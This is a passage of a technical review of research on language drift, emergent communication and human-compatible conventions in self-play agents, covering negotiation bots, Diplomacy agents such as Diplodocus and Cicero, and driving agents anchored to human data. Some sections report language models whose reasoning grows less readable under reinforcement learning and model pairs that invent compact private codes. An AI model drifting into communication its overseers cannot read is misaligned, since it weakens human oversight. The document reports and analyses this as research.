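The programs could still hold a conversation with people, so the precautions largely preserved their English. But reinforcement learning raised the score with the simulated partner and lowered it with people. With people, it scored slightly higher than imitation only if failed negotiations are left out, at 6.4 points against 6.2. People often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and Lewis and colleagues say their simulated partner did not capture this well. Some programs also stopped using "I agree" as people do, though their words were still ordinary English. They began a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found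 frustrating.

### Which should come first

Researchers who study how programs invent languages often proposed the opposite order, in which programs first develop a language through self-play and supervised learning later brings it closer to a human one. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared the two orders in two games. In one, a speaker described an object with six properties in an artificial language, and a listener had to identify each property. In the other, the speaker described a photograph in English, and the listener had to pick it out from ten photographs. The researchers wanted a listener that would do well with an expert speaker of the target language.

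In both games, the best results came from using all the examples first and then self-play. A simplified case shows why. Suppose self-play has taught a listener that "a" means red, "b" means blue and "c" means green, but the group uses "b" for red. If the listener then learns from one example, it changes the meaning of "b" and leaves the rest alone, so "a" and "b" both mean red and no word means blue. If the listener sees the example first, self-play can assign "a" and "c" to blue and green, giving a complete code that fits the example. The listener may still have "a" and "c" the wrong way round, so it needs another example to be sure.

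Lowe and colleagues observed the first kind of failure in a game with ten words. They also tried starting from a set of invented languages that had the same structure as the target language and differed only in word order and word meanings. Even then, the listener needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as a listener trained with supervision first.

In the photograph game, however, listeners that learned from the examples once and then only from self-play did much worse than those that kept alternating between the two. A period of self-play usually made the listener worse at understanding English, but the next period of supervision more than made up for it. Keeping the speaker fixed after its initial training helped slightly. The alternating schedules differed little in performance, and Lowe and colleagues were unsure whether their ranking would hold elsewhere.

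This result affects Lerer and Peysakhovich's suggestion to gradually reduce the weight on the data to zero. Doing so is safe when everyone already drives on the left, because a driver who strays to the right loses reward. But a speaker who drops a word loses no reward if the listener still understands, so the reward does not correct the change. A convention with many equally good variants may therefore need data throughout training.

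### Learning from an earlier version of itself

Lu and colleagues found a way to limit drift without returning to the human examples. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with a speaker and listener that have already learned from human language, and repeats four steps:

1. The program copies both agents. The copies are the teachers, and the originals are the students.
2. The teachers practise the task together for a limited time.
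3. The teacher speaker describes a set of situations, and the student speaker learns to imitate these descriptions, also for a limited time.
4. The student listener practises with the new student speaker.

The method relies on regular patterns being easier to learn than quirks. A student with little time to imitate its teacher should pick up the teacher's useful habits but miss many of its odd ones. In most rounds, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

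In the main test, a translation game, the speaker translated French captions into English and the listener translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. Lu and colleagues scored both translations out of 100 with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The initial scores were 29.4 for English and 15.7 for German. Training on the reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

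Mixing human examples into training created a trade-off between the two goals. With a weight of 0.1 on the examples, the German score rose by 11.8 points, but the English drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, but the German scores were 0.9 and 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. The examples came from a different set of texts than the captions, which may explain part of this trade-off.

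When Lu and colleagues stopped seeded iterated learning partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score immediately fell sharply. The method therefore has to continue for as long as the agents train on the reward. It also depends heavily on what the agents learned at the start, since they see no human text after that. In the follow-up *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that seeded iterated learning made agents worse at predicting human text, while training that mixed in human examples could collapse in its late stages. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

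### Drift in large language models

The programs in these experiments were small networks trained on limited amounts of text. Large language models are first trained on far more, but reinforcement learning can still change their language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only if the final answer is correct. They measure drift as the KL divergence of the model's language from human language, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that this kind of training sets no limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers correct. Supervised learning does set a limit, because the loss rises when the model assigns too little probability to the recorded text.

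They tested this on three small models with school mathematics problems, training each with five seeds per method. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they asked other models to guess the final answer from part of it, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned by reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples, even when accuracy was similar. One Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Models that differed only in seed also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning, which suggests that each run had changed the reasoning in its own way. Qwen, which could solve many of the problems before training, showed no such loss of readability.

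Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can get, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The proof supports this conclusion only weakly, because reward is highest when the model is certain of the most likely answer, and their definition counts growing certainty as drift even if the reasoning stays readable. They have not yet tested this result, and their experiments use one dataset and models trained alone rather than with each other.

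Models that talk to each other can also stop using English without any further training. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) paired language models to treat a fictional alien. One model saw the symptoms, and the other had the list of treatments. The models kept to English when they had 2,000 characters for each case. When they had only 150 characters and could discuss their methods between cases, commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic often invented codes. One pair used "@L12gA" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Different pairs invented different codes, even when they used the same model.

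The researchers then replaced one member of each pair with a newcomer that could see the messages and outcomes from up to ten earlier cases, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more cases they saw, though results varied widely. With one code, the success rate rose from 84.8% for the original pair to 97.0% for the new pair, while with another it fell from 93.9% to 54.5%. An older open model, Llama 3.3, never invented a code but could partly learn one from these records.

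Newcomers could also ask questions, such as "P7?", which an agent learning only from recordings cannot do. They asked less often about expressions built from meaningful parts, such as "12s" for 12 seconds, than about arbitrary labels. Seeing more cases reduced their questions about the built expressions but not about the labels. A newcomer can work out a new combination from parts it knows, but not an arbitrary label it has never seen in use.

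Conversation alone does not always produce drift. *SCARCE* (2026) examined the private reasoning of language models that negotiated with each other and reports that their phrasing barely changed from round to round, although their behaviour did.

Researchers have also returned to self-play to train large language models. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a social deduction game. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both sets tasks and answers them, without new human examples. The algorithm keeps a copy of the original model and calculates the KL divergence between the model in training and this copy, so the copy serves as a record of the language the model started with.

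## Keeping self-play close to a model of human behaviour

Researchers also use a fixed reference model when they train agents to drive or play games with people. They first train this model, called an anchor policy, on the group's behaviour, usually by behavioural cloning. They then train the agent by self-play and penalise it for departing from the anchor.

### From recorded situations to every situation

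OSP encourages agreement only in the situations that appear in the recordings. Suppose a simulated town has 500 junctions and the recordings show local drivers at five of them. At the other 495, an OSP agent is guided only by the reward and whatever its network carries over from the five. An anchor policy predicts what a local driver would do at all 500, so the penalty can apply wherever the agent goes. Cornelisse and colleagues use this kind of penalty for driving, comparing the agent with the anchor in the situations the agent visits during self-play.

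The new penalty is closely related to OSP's. In a given situation, let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the agent does. The KL divergence from anchor to agent is

D(τ‖π) = Σₐ τ(a) log [τ(a) / π(a)] = Σₐ τ(a) log τ(a) − Σₐ τ(a) log π(a)

Training cannot change the first sum, because the anchor is fixed. The second sum, with its minus sign, is OSP's data term with the anchor's predictions as the labels. An anchor that keeps right with probability 0.8 has the same effect as averaging the data term over ten recordings of that situation, eight in which the driver keeps right and two in which the driver keeps left. If the anchor gives one action probability 1, the penalty is −log π(a) for that action, as in OSP.

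The anchor's only information about the group comes from the recordings, so its predictions at the 495 other junctions depend on which junctions its network treats as similar to the five recorded ones. If it gives left and right equal probability at a junction, the penalty only makes the agent more random there. If it gives the wrong side a high probability, the penalty pushes the agent towards that side. The reward can correct some of these errors. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024), agents learned to ignore many of their anchor's mistakes.

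### The opposite direction

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so researchers have to choose which way to measure it. The divergence from anchor to agent is infinite if the agent never takes an action that the anchor sometimes takes, and the divergence from agent to anchor is infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action that the anchor never takes. For example, if the anchor keeps right 80% of the time, a driver who always keeps right has an infinite penalty in the first direction but a penalty of only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, in the second.

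The second direction has a simple solution. Let Q(a) be the payoff the agent can expect from action a, given how the others behave. The agent maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π‖τ)

To find the best π, define a candidate policy

π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ[log π\*(a) − log τ(a) + log Z]. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms containing τ cancel and leave

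λ log Z − λ D(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. The agent's probabilities are proportional to the anchor's probabilities times exp(Q/λ). When λ is very large, the agent copies the anchor. When λ is close to zero, it takes the action with the highest payoff, unless the anchor gives that action zero probability.

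The first direction gives π(a) = λτ(a) / (c − Q(a)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy gives some probability to every action that the anchor uses, however low the action's payoff.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky, and Cornelisse and colleagues in their later driving work, measure the KL divergence from anchor to agent. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, measure it from agent to anchor in the board game Diplomacy, because this simplified the analysis and the program. They add that Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method that AlphaZero uses for chess and Go, implicitly uses the other direction. In their experience, using a reasonable penalty mattered more than its exact form.

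### The driving game with an anchor

The two-driver game shows what the penalty does to the rival conventions. Suppose both drivers keep right with probability p, each gets a payoff of 1 when they match, and the anchor keeps right with probability 0.8. Keeping right then earns p on average, and keeping left earns 1 − p. With the divergence measured from agent to anchor, the solution must satisfy

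p / (1 − p) = 4 exp[(2p − 1)/λ]

The 4 is the ratio in the anchor's 0.8 to 0.2 preference for right. At λ = 0.5, the only solution is p ≈ 0.96. As p rises, the logarithm of the left side rises at a rate of at least 4 and that of the right side at exactly 4, so the two sides can be equal at only one value of p.

When λ is below about 0.22, there is a second stable solution in which the drivers keep left. The table also shows which starting values of p lead to this solution if the drivers repeatedly update their policies by the formula.

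| λ | Solution on the right | Solution on the left | Starting values that lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | none | none |
| 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.04 | below 0.25 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.0002 | below 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | below 0.5 |

Strengthening the anchor therefore makes the wrong convention less likely, and a strong enough anchor removes it. If starting values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, self-play ends on the wrong side 50% of the time without an anchor, 41% at λ = 0.1, and 25% at λ = 0.2.

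The required penalty strength also depends on how strongly the anchor favours one side. If the anchor keeps right 99% of the time, λ only has to exceed about 0.12 to remove the wrong convention. If the anchor is split evenly, λ has to exceed 0.5, and the drivers then choose left or right with equal probability.

The direction of the divergence also makes some difference. When it is measured from anchor to agent, the wrong convention disappears at about λ = 0.17. Below that value, drivers on the wrong side keep right more often, about 10% of the time at λ = 0.1 compared with 0.02% in the table, because under this penalty they can never completely give up an action that the anchor uses.

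A strong anchor can also cause mistakes. At λ = 0.5, the drivers still stray to the left 4% of the time, even if everyone in the group keeps right. A designer can fix this by lowering λ once the drivers have settled on keeping right, as Lerer and Peysakhovich suggested for OSP.

### Training a best response to cloned partners

A designer could also use the clone as the agent's training partner instead of using it in the penalty. In the driving game, if the clone keeps right 80% of the time, the agent's expected reward is 0.8 for keeping right and 0.2 for keeping left. Ordinary reinforcement learning will then learn to always keep right from any starting point, and the designer doesn't have to choose λ.

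Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it for a shared reward of 20. Carroll and colleagues contrast their method with OSP, which assumes that the group has settled into an equilibrium. Their agent can also learn to work with people who play badly, because it treats the partner's behaviour as part of the environment.

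The researchers recorded people playing about 16 games together in each of five kitchen layouts. They trained one clone on half of the recordings to be the agent's training partner, and a second clone on the other half to stand in for a human during testing. The agent started in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the first clone.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but struggled to match the clone when paired with the proxy, while the agent trained with the clone did much better. The researchers recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent earned more than the self-play agents in three layouts and about as much as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage across all five layouts was statistically significant.

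Some of the self-play agents' failures came from conventions. In one layout, the cooks can move around a ring clockwise or anticlockwise. The self-play agents usually expected one direction in each part of the task, while people had no fixed preference, so agents and people kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible about its route. In another layout, the self-play agents used only one of two pots and waited while the person filled the other. People sometimes learned an agent's habits and worked around them, which may be why the gap between methods was smaller with people than with the proxy.

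The method depends on the quality of the clone. In two layouts that needed a joint strategy, the clones were poor models of people, and Carroll and colleagues attribute the agent's weaker results there to this. They also tried a planning program that calculated its moves from the first clone's behaviour. It got stuck in loops when paired with the proxy, the second clone, even though both clones came from recordings of the same kind of play.

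An agent trained as a best response to a clone of human behaviour can exploit the clone's errors as readily as real regularities. If nobody in the recordings pulls out in front of a bus, and the cloned bus driver brakes whenever something unfamiliar appears, the agent will learn that it can always pull out. In self-play anchored to the clone, the simulated bus driver also learns from crashes, so its reaction doesn't depend entirely on the clone's prediction. The clone also never adapts to its partner, so an agent trained only against it can't learn to make use of people's ability to adapt.

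Later researchers tried to prepare Overcooked agents for many kinds of partner without cloning anyone's behaviour. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, which trains with a deliberately varied set of conventions, scored higher than an expert human partner, and the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.045). *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that if all the training partners play well, they all make onion soup when it scores highest, differing only in how they make it. A person who prefers tomatoes then gets a partner that ignores the tomatoes and spoils the soup by adding onions. Varied self-play can therefore cover many efficient conventions and still miss habits that people keep for reasons other than efficiency.

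### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18. Each turn, everyone secretly writes an order for each of their units, such as to stay in place, move, or support another unit, and all orders take effect at once. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders.

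If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. For example, a player with ten centres facing six players with four each scores 100/196, or 51%. Seven equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

A single unit usually can't dislodge another, so players need each other's support. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an army next to an enemy's. Ann can attack with Bob's support, or Bob can attack with Ann's. Either plan works, but if both attack or both offer support, the enemy's army stays where it is. A long game contains many such choices, and experienced players have habits for making them.

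Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried the method on a popular two-player version, France against Austria. DORA scored 87% over 26 games with top players of that version, or 78% after a correction for luck. They then trained a DORA agent for the full game and put one copy of each program at a table with six copies of another:

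| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to a model of human play. DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3% when outnumbered by the other, as expected if their conventions are incompatible. The last two rows are better evidence of this because the two runs used the same method with different random seeds, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why both did badly. DORA's 22.8% against DipNet shows that skill can still make up for unfamiliar conventions when the opponents are weak enough.

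The contrast between the two versions fits the theory of zero-sum games. The full game is also zero-sum, because the seven players' scores always add up to 1, but the proof that any equilibrium is good enough holds only for two players.

Starting self-play from a model of human play did not solve the problem. Jacob and colleagues describe how cooperation broke down when researchers continued DipNet's training by self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by starting from human data, using a fixed model of human play to propose actions during training, and stopping early. Their agent scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, but Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted only 37.8% of people's orders, and DORA 29.1%.

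### Search with a human anchor

Jacob and colleagues used the anchor to plan each move rather than to train the agent. Their method, piKL, works as follows on each turn:

1. A network trained on human games, which also serves as the anchor, suggests up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action here is a full set of orders for that player's units.
2. The program simulates the turn many times. In each simulation, every player picks an action at random according to the current probabilities, and a second network estimates the scores that would follow.
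3. The program updates the average payoff Q of each action and makes the new probabilities roughly proportional to τ exp(Q/λ). It repeats this until the probabilities settle.
4. It plays according to the average of these probabilities over all the simulations.

The method is an ordinary search for an equilibrium when λ = 0 and pure imitation when λ is infinite. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the method approaches what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but make worse ones less often.

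The researchers tested how well the method predicted people's orders in 226 games and what it scored against six copies of the anchor. At λ = 0.1, it predicted orders as well as the anchor and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it did slightly better than search without an anchor in both tests. In a mixed pool of eight programs, the version with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar search without an anchor and 7.9% for imitation alone. Most of the gain in strength therefore came from search. The anchor added a little more and made the play much more like people's.

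Jacob and colleagues also proved that the agent's divergence from the anchor eventually falls to at most the largest possible payoff divided by λ. With a maximum score of 1 and λ = 0.1, this limit is 10, which would still allow the agent to choose an action that the anchor chooses about once in 22,000 turns. The guarantee is therefore weak, and the evidence that the agent plays like people comes from the prediction tests.

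### Diplodocus and the tournament with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the anchor during self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They also replaced the single λ with several values. During planning, each simulated player draws a value at random, so some stay close to the anchor and others mainly pursue a high score. The agent plays with a low value, so it chooses strong moves for itself while modelling the other players as partly human-like.

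The driving game shows how this falls between self-play and a best response to a clone. Suppose a share h of the drivers copy an anchor that keeps right 80% of the time, and the rest choose whichever side gives more reward. If the rest all start on the left, a proportion 0.8h of traffic is on the right, so they switch once 0.8h exceeds one half, which happens when h is above 0.625. Setting h = 1 means training with clones alone, while h = 0 is ordinary self-play.

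The researchers trained two versions of the agent, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named after the λ values used to train them. They compared these with DORA and with BRBot, an agent trained as a best response to clones. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people who knew that one player was a program but not which. A total of 62 people took part in the 200 games. The table also gives scores from a separate test with a pool of programs. It ranks the 43 people and agents who played at least five tournament games by a rating that accounts for the strength of their opponents. The ± figures are standard errors.

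| Agent | Score with programs | Score with people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The tournament is good evidence that human data helped, because Diplodocus-High beat DORA by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. It is poor evidence that anchored self-play works better than training with clones, because the 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues also caution against drawing that second conclusion, and add that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

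Diplodocus did clearly better than BRBot in the test with programs, but it may have been favoured because five of the eight programs in the pool used the same kind of anchored planning. The researchers suggest that BRBot learned to rely on the clone's quirks, and that people make fewer terrible moves than a clone does.

Each agent was also tested during training on how well it predicted people's orders. DORA moved away from human play as training went on, and so did an agent that had started from a model of human play. Diplodocus-High, which stayed anchored to such a model throughout training, improved its score and kept predicting people well. Starting from a model of human play was therefore not enough to keep an agent close to it.

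### Convention learning or stronger play

Some evidence suggests that these gains come from learning people's conventions rather than simply from playing better. An agent trained with DORA's method beat top players in the two-player game, where conventions don't matter, but DORA came 32nd in the seven-player tournament. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. One praised Diplodocus-Low for signalling alliances as people do, through the units it built and the moves it supported. Another complained that BRBot signalled friendship to every other power at once, which gives none of them any information.

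The experts disagreed about Diplodocus-Low's play, which one called exceptional and another called very weak. They criticised DORA for blunders unrelated to cooperation, so a clash of conventions does not fully explain its poor result with people.

The chess and Go results of Jacob and colleagues are another reason for caution. Adding search to a model of human play raised its accuracy in predicting the moves of fairly strong chess players from 53.2% to 54.3%, and of Go professionals from 57.8% to 58.5%. Both games are two-player and zero-sum, so these gains can't come from learning to coordinate. Search improves the predictions because people plan ahead. Some of the improvement in Diplomacy probably has the same cause.

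The values of λ suggest that the anchor affects Diplodocus's predictions of other players more than its own moves. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. If one action is expected to score 0.001 more than another, on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula multiplies the odds in its favour by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The anchor therefore affects its own choices only between actions of almost equal value, such as which of two allies should attack. Conventions often settle such choices. When Diplodocus predicts what others will do, some of the players it simulates use λ = 0.1, for which the same difference in score changes the odds by only 1%. But predicting human mistakes would also raise an agent's score, and this effect cannot be separated from that of knowing human conventions in the tournament results.

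A cleaner test would use two groups of people with different habits. Researchers could train an anchor on each group and check whether each agent did better with its own group than with the other. If the agents had only become stronger players, it shouldn't matter which group they joined.

Later work on Diplomacy has mostly studied the version in which players talk. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Across 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its success is hard to attribute to knowledge of conventions, since it could also propose a plan and ask for agreement. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most games but concluded that people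 still communicate and persuade better, which suggests that strong tactics account for much of its success.

More recent tests provide little evidence about human conventions because they use programs as opponents. *DipLLM* (2025) evaluated a language model in no-press games against six copies of other agents, including Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had various language models play France against six copies of one small model. OpenAI's o3 outscored another model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points when players couldn't exchange messages, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 when they could. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared people's messages from 4,000 human games with those of language models, but did not test whether more human-like messages lead to better results.

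The Diplomacy work also does not show how little data an anchor needs. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on a collection of more than 150,000 human games, and the Diplodocus researchers set aside about 630 games just to check predictions. OSP learned a traffic convention from 20 observations, but these were of simulated drivers rather than people.

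## Learning human driving conventions from small amounts of data

Research on driving gives a better idea of how much human data an anchor needs. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated traffic, the agents only had to learn which side of the road to use. Real drivers must also coordinate on who goes first, how much room to leave and how fast to travel.

### Yielding, gaps and speed

Suppose parked vans leave room for only one car, and two cars arrive from opposite directions. A driver gets 1 for going first, 0.8 for waiting while the other goes, 0 if both wait, and −10 if both go. There are two equilibria, one for each driver going first, so the drivers need a way to choose between them. One group might let the nearer car go first, while another expects the driver with the vans on his side to wait. Either rule works if everyone follows it. An agent that has learned to go whenever it is nearer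 will sometimes enter the gap at the same time as a person who expects it to wait.

In self-play, an agent surrounded by copies of itself may also get used to driving closer to other cars than human comfort and reaction times allow, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out. In their simulator, each driver chooses a new action ten times a second. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car travels 1.5 metres between actions, whereas a person who takes a second to react travels 15 metres before braking. Pulling in a few metres ahead of another car may therefore be dangerous around people even if it is safe among copies.

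Speed is partly a convention too, since a driver who goes much faster or slower than the surrounding traffic causes problems for everyone. But self-play agents also hurry for a reason unrelated to other drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues found that plain self-play agents averaged 38 steps of a tenth of a second per journey, while agents trained with some human data averaged 64. They attribute the difference to the discounting of future rewards, which was 1% per step in their training. At that rate, a goal worth 1 point is worth 0.68 at the start of a 38-step journey and 0.53 at the start of a 64-step one. Hurrying would give a higher expected return even if it raised the risk of a crash by nine percentage points and an agent that crashed lost its goal and received a penalty of 1. Human data can correct this haste, but it does so by compensating for a flaw in the reward, not by helping agents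 choose between conventions.

### Recorded traffic as a stand-in for people

Researchers cannot safely test new agents on the public, so they often use recordings as a proxy for human drivers. Most of the work described here uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains about 500,000 nine-second training scenes recorded by sensors on Waymo's self-driving cars. In a replay test, the agent drives one vehicle and everything else follows its recorded path. The replayed drivers do not react to the agent, so if it stops where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind will drive into it.

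Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that plain self-play agents do badly in such tests. They placed an agent in 1,000 busy scenes and varied who drove the other cars. They scored each journey out of 100 for comfort and lane keeping, but gave zero to any that ended in an at-fault collision, off the road or short of the goal. The agent averaged 59.5 among copies of itself and 38.8 among replayed drivers. Replayed cars make the test harder because they never react, but that cannot fully explain the drop, because a program that imitates human driving got its best score among them.

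More self-play did not help the agent avoid collisions with cars unlike itself. Distelzweig and colleagues continued self-play for 100 billion steps and tested the agent along the way. It almost never caused a collision with its copies, but it caused roughly ten times as many with cars that followed a simple rule-based model, and that rate did not fall steadily as training went on. Adding rewards for comfort and lane keeping increased the difference between the two collision rates.

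### Human-Regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky took the first step towards fixing this with a small amount of human data. Their method, Human-Regularized PPO, is named after proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave agents 1 point for reaching their destination and relied on an anchor for good driving habits, whereas the developers of GIGAFLOW, a later system, wrote separate rewards for those habits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained the anchor on 200 Waymo scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. They used only the movements of the vehicle that made each recording, because its position was measured more accurately than those of the cars around it.

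The agents then trained by self-play in the same 200 scenes, with a small penalty for departing from the anchor. These are the results in 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic:

| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 43.95% | 14.40% | 19.05% |
| Plain self-play | 67.40% | 27.30% | 7.00% |
| Human-Regularized PPO | 76.30% | 14.65% | 9.25% |
| Same penalty, trained among replays | 72.65% | 11.35% | 11.90% |

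Thirty minutes of data nearly halved the agents' collision rate when they drove among replayed human drivers. When they drove only with copies of themselves in the new scenes, the rates were much closer, at 6.40% with the anchor and 8.94% without it. Most of the benefit therefore appeared when the other drivers were unfamiliar, as one would expect if the anchor had taught the agents something about people. The agents trained with the anchor also left the road more often than plain self-play agents did. Agents that trained among replays collided less, but fewer reached their goals.

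A collision on one journey in seven is still far too many. The simulator was a bottleneck because it ran at only about 2,000 steps per second, and 140 million steps of self-play took five days. Two later projects have superseded this method, one by using a stronger anchor and the other by using far more self-play.

### A more powerful anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple clone with SMART, a model that predicts how every road user in a scene will move next, much as a language model predicts the next word. The version used had learned from about 500,000 scenes. SMART receives the whole scene as input, while the agent receives only what is within 50 metres, so SMART can use information the agent lacks to estimate whether a move was human-like. The agents trained for a billion steps in 10,000 scenes, with a penalty for departing from SMART's predictions and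 a reward for actions to which SMART assigned a high probability.

The researchers measured realism with Waymo's standard test. A program simulates each scene 32 times and scores higher the more closely its spread of speeds, distances between cars and positions on the road matches what people did. Plain self-play scored 0.710, Human-Regularized PPO 0.716, and the SMART-anchored agents 0.741. SMART itself scored 0.720, or 0.766 after further training on its own simulated driving. The SMART-anchored agents were about 50 times smaller than SMART and simulated traffic about ten times faster.

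The strength of the penalty might explain the advantage over Human-Regularized PPO. With that method's clone, training became unstable at penalty weights above 0.01, whereas with SMART, Chang and colleagues could raise the weight to about 1. The amount of data does not explain the advantage, because they trained the clone on the full dataset too.

The quality of the anchor mattered less than one might expect. Chang and colleagues also tried a much smaller SMART model, which scored 0.636 for realism, and the agents anchored to it scored 0.732. They conclude that the anchor guides the agents without limiting how well they can drive. This suggests that a weak anchor trained on little data might also be good enough, though the comparison varied the model and not the amount of data.

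A realism score does not always reflect how well an agent drives. In one scene, the agent got a low score for continuing safely along the road because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Sensor errors can also make recorded cars appear to overlap, in which case agents that collide score better.

Chang and colleagues designed their agents mainly as traffic for testing other driving programs. Unlike replayed cars, the agents can brake or give way in response to the program being tested. The researchers compared the scores that driving programs received in different kinds of traffic. Scores in replayed traffic matched scores among SMART cars more closely than scores among the new agents, especially for collisions. The researchers take this as a sign that their agents react more naturally. The result does show that the agents behave less like replays, but only a comparison with real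 drivers could show that they react as people would.

### Thirty minutes of data and 63 years of practice

Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the simple clone and measured how much data it needs. They call their method spiced self-play, because a little human data changes the result as a little spice changes a stew. It has two stages:

1. **Train the anchor.** The researchers took 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 Waymo scenes, which gave about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving. For each tenth of a second, they worked out how far the recording vehicle moved forwards and sideways and how much it turned. They trained a clone to predict these movements, then froze it.
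2. **Train the agent.** A new policy started from scratch and practised for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. It gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. A penalty with a fixed weight of 0.075 kept it close to the clone in the situations it met.

Cornelisse and colleagues had the policy control every car, cyclist and pedestrian during self-play, so human behaviour could reach their agents only through the anchor. This makes it easier to say how much human driving the agents learned from. Chang and colleagues replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists in their main experiment, so their agents could also have picked up some human behaviour from those recordings. Training Cornelisse and colleagues' policy took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

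They tested the best policies in 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. An arrival was safe if the agent reached its goal without any collision and without leaving the road.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Safe arrivals |
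|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

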